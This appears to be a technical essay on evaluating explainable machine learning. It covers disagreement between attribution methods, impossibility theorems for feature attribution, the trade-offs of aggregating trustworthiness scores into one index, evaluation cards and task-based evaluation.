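In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

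Krishna and colleagues derived six measures from these interviews. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both. For the obstacle alarm, max(x₁, x₂) + 0.5 · x₃, at (1, 0.9, 1), integrated gradients gives (1, 0, 0.5) and occlusion gives (0.1, 0, 0.5). The top two features in both are the first camera and the radar, so feature agreement for k = 2 is 1, but their order is reversed, so rank agreement is 0.

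The researchers then compared six explainers on criminal risk scores, credit applications, news texts and photographs. For a neural network that predicted risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. For news texts, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP gave very similar rankings of whole regions (correlation 0.90), while the rankings of single pixels by integrated gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

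Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes, while the second measures contributions.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 of them academics, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for the gradient multiplied by the input. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts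 at work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested using a metric such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% combines the first two groups, which total 12 people.

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report similar results from a later survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, who were asked about a recent project. Respondents had chosen their explainer mainly because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% cited rigorous research. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem for 44.1%. Even so, about three quarters found explanations at least moderately helpful, though people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer.

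*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This reduces confusion for users, but it changes the model instead of showing which explanation of the original was right. Metrics don't settle the choice either. According to *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, there are now so many metrics for choosing an explainer that users still don't know how to proceed.

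### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions, popular attributions can be no more informative than a coin toss. The questions concern how a model's output changes if one feature of an input x changes by up to δ and the others stay fixed. A loan applicant may ask whether a higher credit score would help her, and an engineer may ask whether a watermark affects the diagnosis of an X-ray.

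The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Complete means that the attributions add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The proof also assumes that features can vary continuously around x and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

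Two models with one feature each illustrate the idea. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model P is f(x) = x. Model Q rises with a slope of 1.5 until x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises P's output and lowers Q's. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

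Suppose a user sees the attribution of 1 and answers "falling" with probability q. She is right about Q with probability q and right about P with probability 1 − q. These two probabilities add up to 1 whatever rule she uses, as they would if she ignored the attribution. In the theorem's terms,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is her chance of recognising a falling model and specificity her chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model on which she does worst.

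Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers studying cancer trials who had concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. That conclusion does not follow in general, because a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when the model's output changes steeply with that feature near the input being explained.

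The theorem covers the worst case, so attributions might still work better on ordinary networks. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions showed the direction or the size of a feature's local effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was on single pixels, though, and people usually read a heatmap by region.

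Querying the model works better for such questions. Suppose that the output cannot change faster than L times the change in a feature, and an engineer wants to know whether a change of up to δ can move the output by at least ε. If she tries n random values of the feature, she never raises a false alarm, and her chance of detecting a real effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows quickly if several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a chance of over 90% would require about 20,000 queries.

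### Why no approximation is best everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight explainers, among them LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients, all fit a simple model g to the original model f near an input x₀. Each looks for the g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures how far f and g differ after that change. The explainers differ only in which changes they consider and how they measure the difference. Occlusion switches single features on or off, for example, while integrated gradients compares slopes along the line from zero to the input.

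Their "no free lunch" theorem states that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. For any explanation, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. This is because every simple model has a worst error of at least d over all inputs, so one can find an input with an error that large and build a neighbourhood around it. The theorem requires only that the loss ℓ be zero exactly when the simple model and the model being explained agree, but the bound is trivial if d is zero.

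We can calculate d for the alarm from the four readings in which the radar is off and each camera reports 0 or 1. Any linear surrogate has the same total output for (0, 0) and (1, 1) as for (1, 0) and (0, 1). The alarm's totals for these pairs are 1 and 2, so the sizes of the surrogate's four errors must add up to at least 1, and at least one error must be 0.25 or more. The surrogate x₁ + 0.5 · x₃, which uses the gradient as weights, is exact near (1, 0.9, 1) but wrong by 1 when only the second camera reports an obstacle.

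### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems leave room for useful explanations. Han and colleagues' result implies that there is a best explanation once someone has chosen the neighbourhood, the loss and the type of simple model. The neighbourhood where that explanation fails may contain only inputs that never occur. If the original model is linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models from the simple class, since an explainer that cannot recover one of these is a poor choice for more complicated models. Their theorem does not cover explainers such as Grad-CAM, which do not fit a simple model to the original.

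The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a more serious criticism of the methods it covers, because it shows that they can fail to describe how the model behaves near the input, which is what the user asks about. But it doesn't show that they wrongly divide the change in output from the baseline among the features. It also assumes that the user sees the attribution for only one input. If she computed attributions for a second input nearby, with the same baseline, the difference between the two sums would equal the change in output between the inputs. She could learn this with less computation by running the model on both inputs.

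The theorem does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes. How large those changes can be depends on what else the user knows. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a model's output and gradient at one input are uninformative about other inputs if the model could be a polynomial of any degree, because some polynomial matches them and also fits any set of outputs at the other inputs. They become informative if the gradient is bounded and changes smoothly. If the slope in some direction is s and changes by at most β per unit of distance, then moving a distance λ in that direction raises the output by at least λs − βλ²/2. With s = 0.5 and β = 1, the output is higher at any distance below 1.

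The theorems concern explanations rather than scores, so they do not rule out combining scores. But they show that a faithfulness score means little without the question and the neighbourhood it refers to, and averaging it with other scores does not add that information.

### From a tree of attributes to one number

In a 2023 paper from the Confiance.ai programme, Mattioli and colleagues call explainability qualitative but propose a way to include it in an overall trustworthiness score. They use multi-criteria decision aiding, a set of methods for comparing options on several criteria that may conflict. Engineers first arrange the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root and elementary attributes as the leaves. Explainability could belong under ethics or under interaction with people, and the programme places it under interaction while admitting that the choice is arbitrary.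 In the 2024 review, Awadid and colleagues make explainability one of six "macro-attributes", whose values come from combining the attributes below them.

Each leaf gets a metric. Since the metrics have different units, a utility function converts each one to a scale from 0, where the property is completely absent, to 1, where it fully satisfies the stakeholder. An aggregation function F then combines the results:

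u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

The function F, which combines the utilities into one score, must equal 0 when every utility is 0 and 1 when every utility is 1, and it must never fall when a utility rises. The most common choice is a weighted sum, with larger weights for criteria that matter more to the stakeholder.

Suppose that explanation A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.4 for comprehensibility, while B scores 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows their weighted sums.

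| Weight of faithfulness | Weight of comprehensibility | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, with a different utility function | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A wins if the weight on faithfulness is above about 0.57, and B wins if it is lower. In the last row, the weights are equal, but the utility function converts a comprehensibility score of 0.4 into 0.8 and a score of 0.8 into 1.0. A team might choose this function if its engineers have plenty of time to study an explanation and gain little from a clearer one. Both functions keep A and B in the same order on comprehensibility but produce different winners. If the scores come from user ratings, which usually support only an ordinal scale, the ratings alone cannot show which function is right.

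Mattioli and colleagues recommend finding the functions with MACBETH, a method in which stakeholders judge how much more attractive one level of performance is than another. The resulting function represents somebody's preferences consistently, but a pilot's preferences may still differ from an accident investigator's.

### Criteria that interact

A weighted sum treats the criteria as independent, which Mattioli and colleagues consider a major limitation. For explanations, it means that better comprehensibility adds the same amount to the score whether the explanation is faithful or not. They suggest the Choquet integral instead, which assigns a value to every set of criteria as well as to each criterion. Arrange the scores from lowest to highest, a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, with a₀ = 0. The integral is then

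Σ (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) · μ(Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the set of criteria with scores of at least aᵢ, and μ(Sᵢ) is the value of doing well on that set. All criteria together have the value 1.

Explanation A scores at least 0.4 on both criteria and a further 0.5 on faithfulness alone, so its total is 0.4 + 0.5 · μ(faithfulness). B's total is 0.6 + 0.2 · μ(comprehensibility). If each criterion alone has a value of 0.5, A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.70, as with equal weights. If that value is only 0.2, because an explanation needs both qualities, A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.64. If it is 0.8, because either quality is nearly enough by itself, A gets 0.80 and B gets 0.76.

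The Choquet integral's extra flexibility requires more decisions. For the six dimensions of explainability in the 2024 review, it needs values for 62 sets of dimensions, whereas a weighted sum needs six weights that add up to 1. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues described the aggregation step as work in progress.

An unfaithful explanation may do more harm if it is easy to understand, because more people will believe it. Even the Choquet integral cannot represent this interaction. F must never fall when a utility rises, so making an unfaithful explanation clearer can never lower its score. Engineers can, however, prevent clarity from raising the total above the faithfulness score by setting the value of comprehensibility alone to 0.

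Some criteria also cannot all be fully met together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if features are collinear (they carry overlapping information), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the alarm's two cameras agreed on every training drive. One trained alarm might rely on the first camera and another, equally accurate, on the second. A faithful ranking would put a different camera first for each alarm, so it would not be stable. Declaring a tie avoids this problem but leaves the ranking incomplete. Any index that includes all three criteria therefore has to reward one at the expense of another.

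### The case for a single index

A buyer who can install only one of two systems has to weigh the criteria somehow. If she writes down her weights before she sees the results, other people can check them, and a supplier cannot persuade her afterwards that only the criterion its system does best on matters. A combined score also lets a company track a product across versions. A regulator who handles hundreds of applications could use one to decide which need a closer look.

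Researchers have published single-number scores, such as the share of records that have an explanation and, for faithfulness alone, the area between perturbation curves. Neither score reflects what a particular stakeholder needs.

A weighted index can combine the scores into one number, but the numbers are comparable between suppliers only if everybody uses the same tests, utility functions and weights. If system A's supplier gave two scores weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and system B's supplier reversed them, they could advertise totals of 0.75 and 0.74. A buyer would see a near tie, although A leads by 0.09 under the first set of weights and B leads by 0.19 under the second. A regulator could prescribe the weights, but would then have to justify using the same ones for pilots, radiologists and loan applicants.

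Small differences may also be due to chance. Suppose each comprehensibility score is the share of correct answers in a forward simulation test with 100 independent answers per explanation. With equal weights, B's lead of 0.05 would be only about 1.6 standard errors, even if the faithfulness scores were exact. If one explanation did better than another on every criterion, the buyer would not need an index, because any positive weights would give the same winner.

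### Profiles and evaluation cards

The simplest alternative is to report the separate scores as a profile. Mattioli and colleagues recommend comparing two systems with radar charts, which show each attribute on its own axis, but point out that these charts do not show how the attributes depend on each other. A profile leaves the weighing to the reader, who may know her needs better than whoever designed the index. She can also set minimum levels. If she requires at least 0.7 for faithfulness, B fails, however clear it is. If she also requires at least 0.5 for comprehensibility, A fails too, and she knows that she needs a better explainer, which an average would not have shown her.

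A profile is only useful if readers know what each score measures. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026), which reviews eleven surveys of metrics, proposes that researchers who introduce a metric attach a standard card to it. The card lists the property the metric is meant to capture, whether the evaluation involves people, the assumptions, the evidence that the metric works, and the cases in which it fails. It also describes how an explainer could score well without being any better ("gaming risk") and which property takes priority if the metric conflicts with others.

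In their card for the deletion test, Gipiškis and Kurasova give deletion priority over insertion when a safety audit has to find the features a model cannot do without. They also warn that correlated features can give a good explanation a bad score, as the alarm's two cameras did. But they call a good result a "high" score, although a smaller area is better in this test. The card template has no entry for whether higher or lower is better, so a reader could easily rank explainers in reverse order.

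Gipiškis and Kurasova describe the card as a minimum standard that does not settle which properties explanations should have. It documents a metric but does not set a pass mark. They suggest adding it to existing conference checklists, but have not yet tested whether this would improve researchers' evaluations.

### Scores tied to a purpose

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability researchers should define their aims before producing more methods. They used a language model to help examine 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% introduced a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. These shares are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25.

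Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that each evaluation state its task, the people involved, what counts as success and which trade-offs are acceptable, rather than rely on a universal benchmark. Robustness may matter most to a regulator's auditor, for instance, while a developer debugging a model may need speed. Like Doshi-Velez and Kim, they want researchers to validate computed metrics with people, but they want this done separately for each task. They therefore treat the value of properties such as stability as a hypothesis to test.

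Testing how well people do a task with an explanation can produce a single number without any weights. Suppose engineers look for 20 planted faults and find 14 with explanation A but only 11 with B. Faithfulness and comprehensibility both affect that result, so nobody has to decide how much each should count. A is not marked down for being hard to read if these engineers can use it anyway. B might do better in a test with drivers who have two seconds to react.

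One objection is that shared standards could emerge from practice, as they did in deep learning, where engineers found working methods long before anyone had a theory of them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was clear because predictions became measurably better, whereas explainability has no such sign of progress. Results on a task could provide one, at least for that task.

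The main drawback is that every new combination of task and users may need its own experiment. Planted faults may also differ from the ones that occur in practice. A system with several groups of users will have several results, so a manufacturer choosing one explainer for both engineers and drivers would still have to weigh the faults that engineers find against the accidents that drivers avoid.
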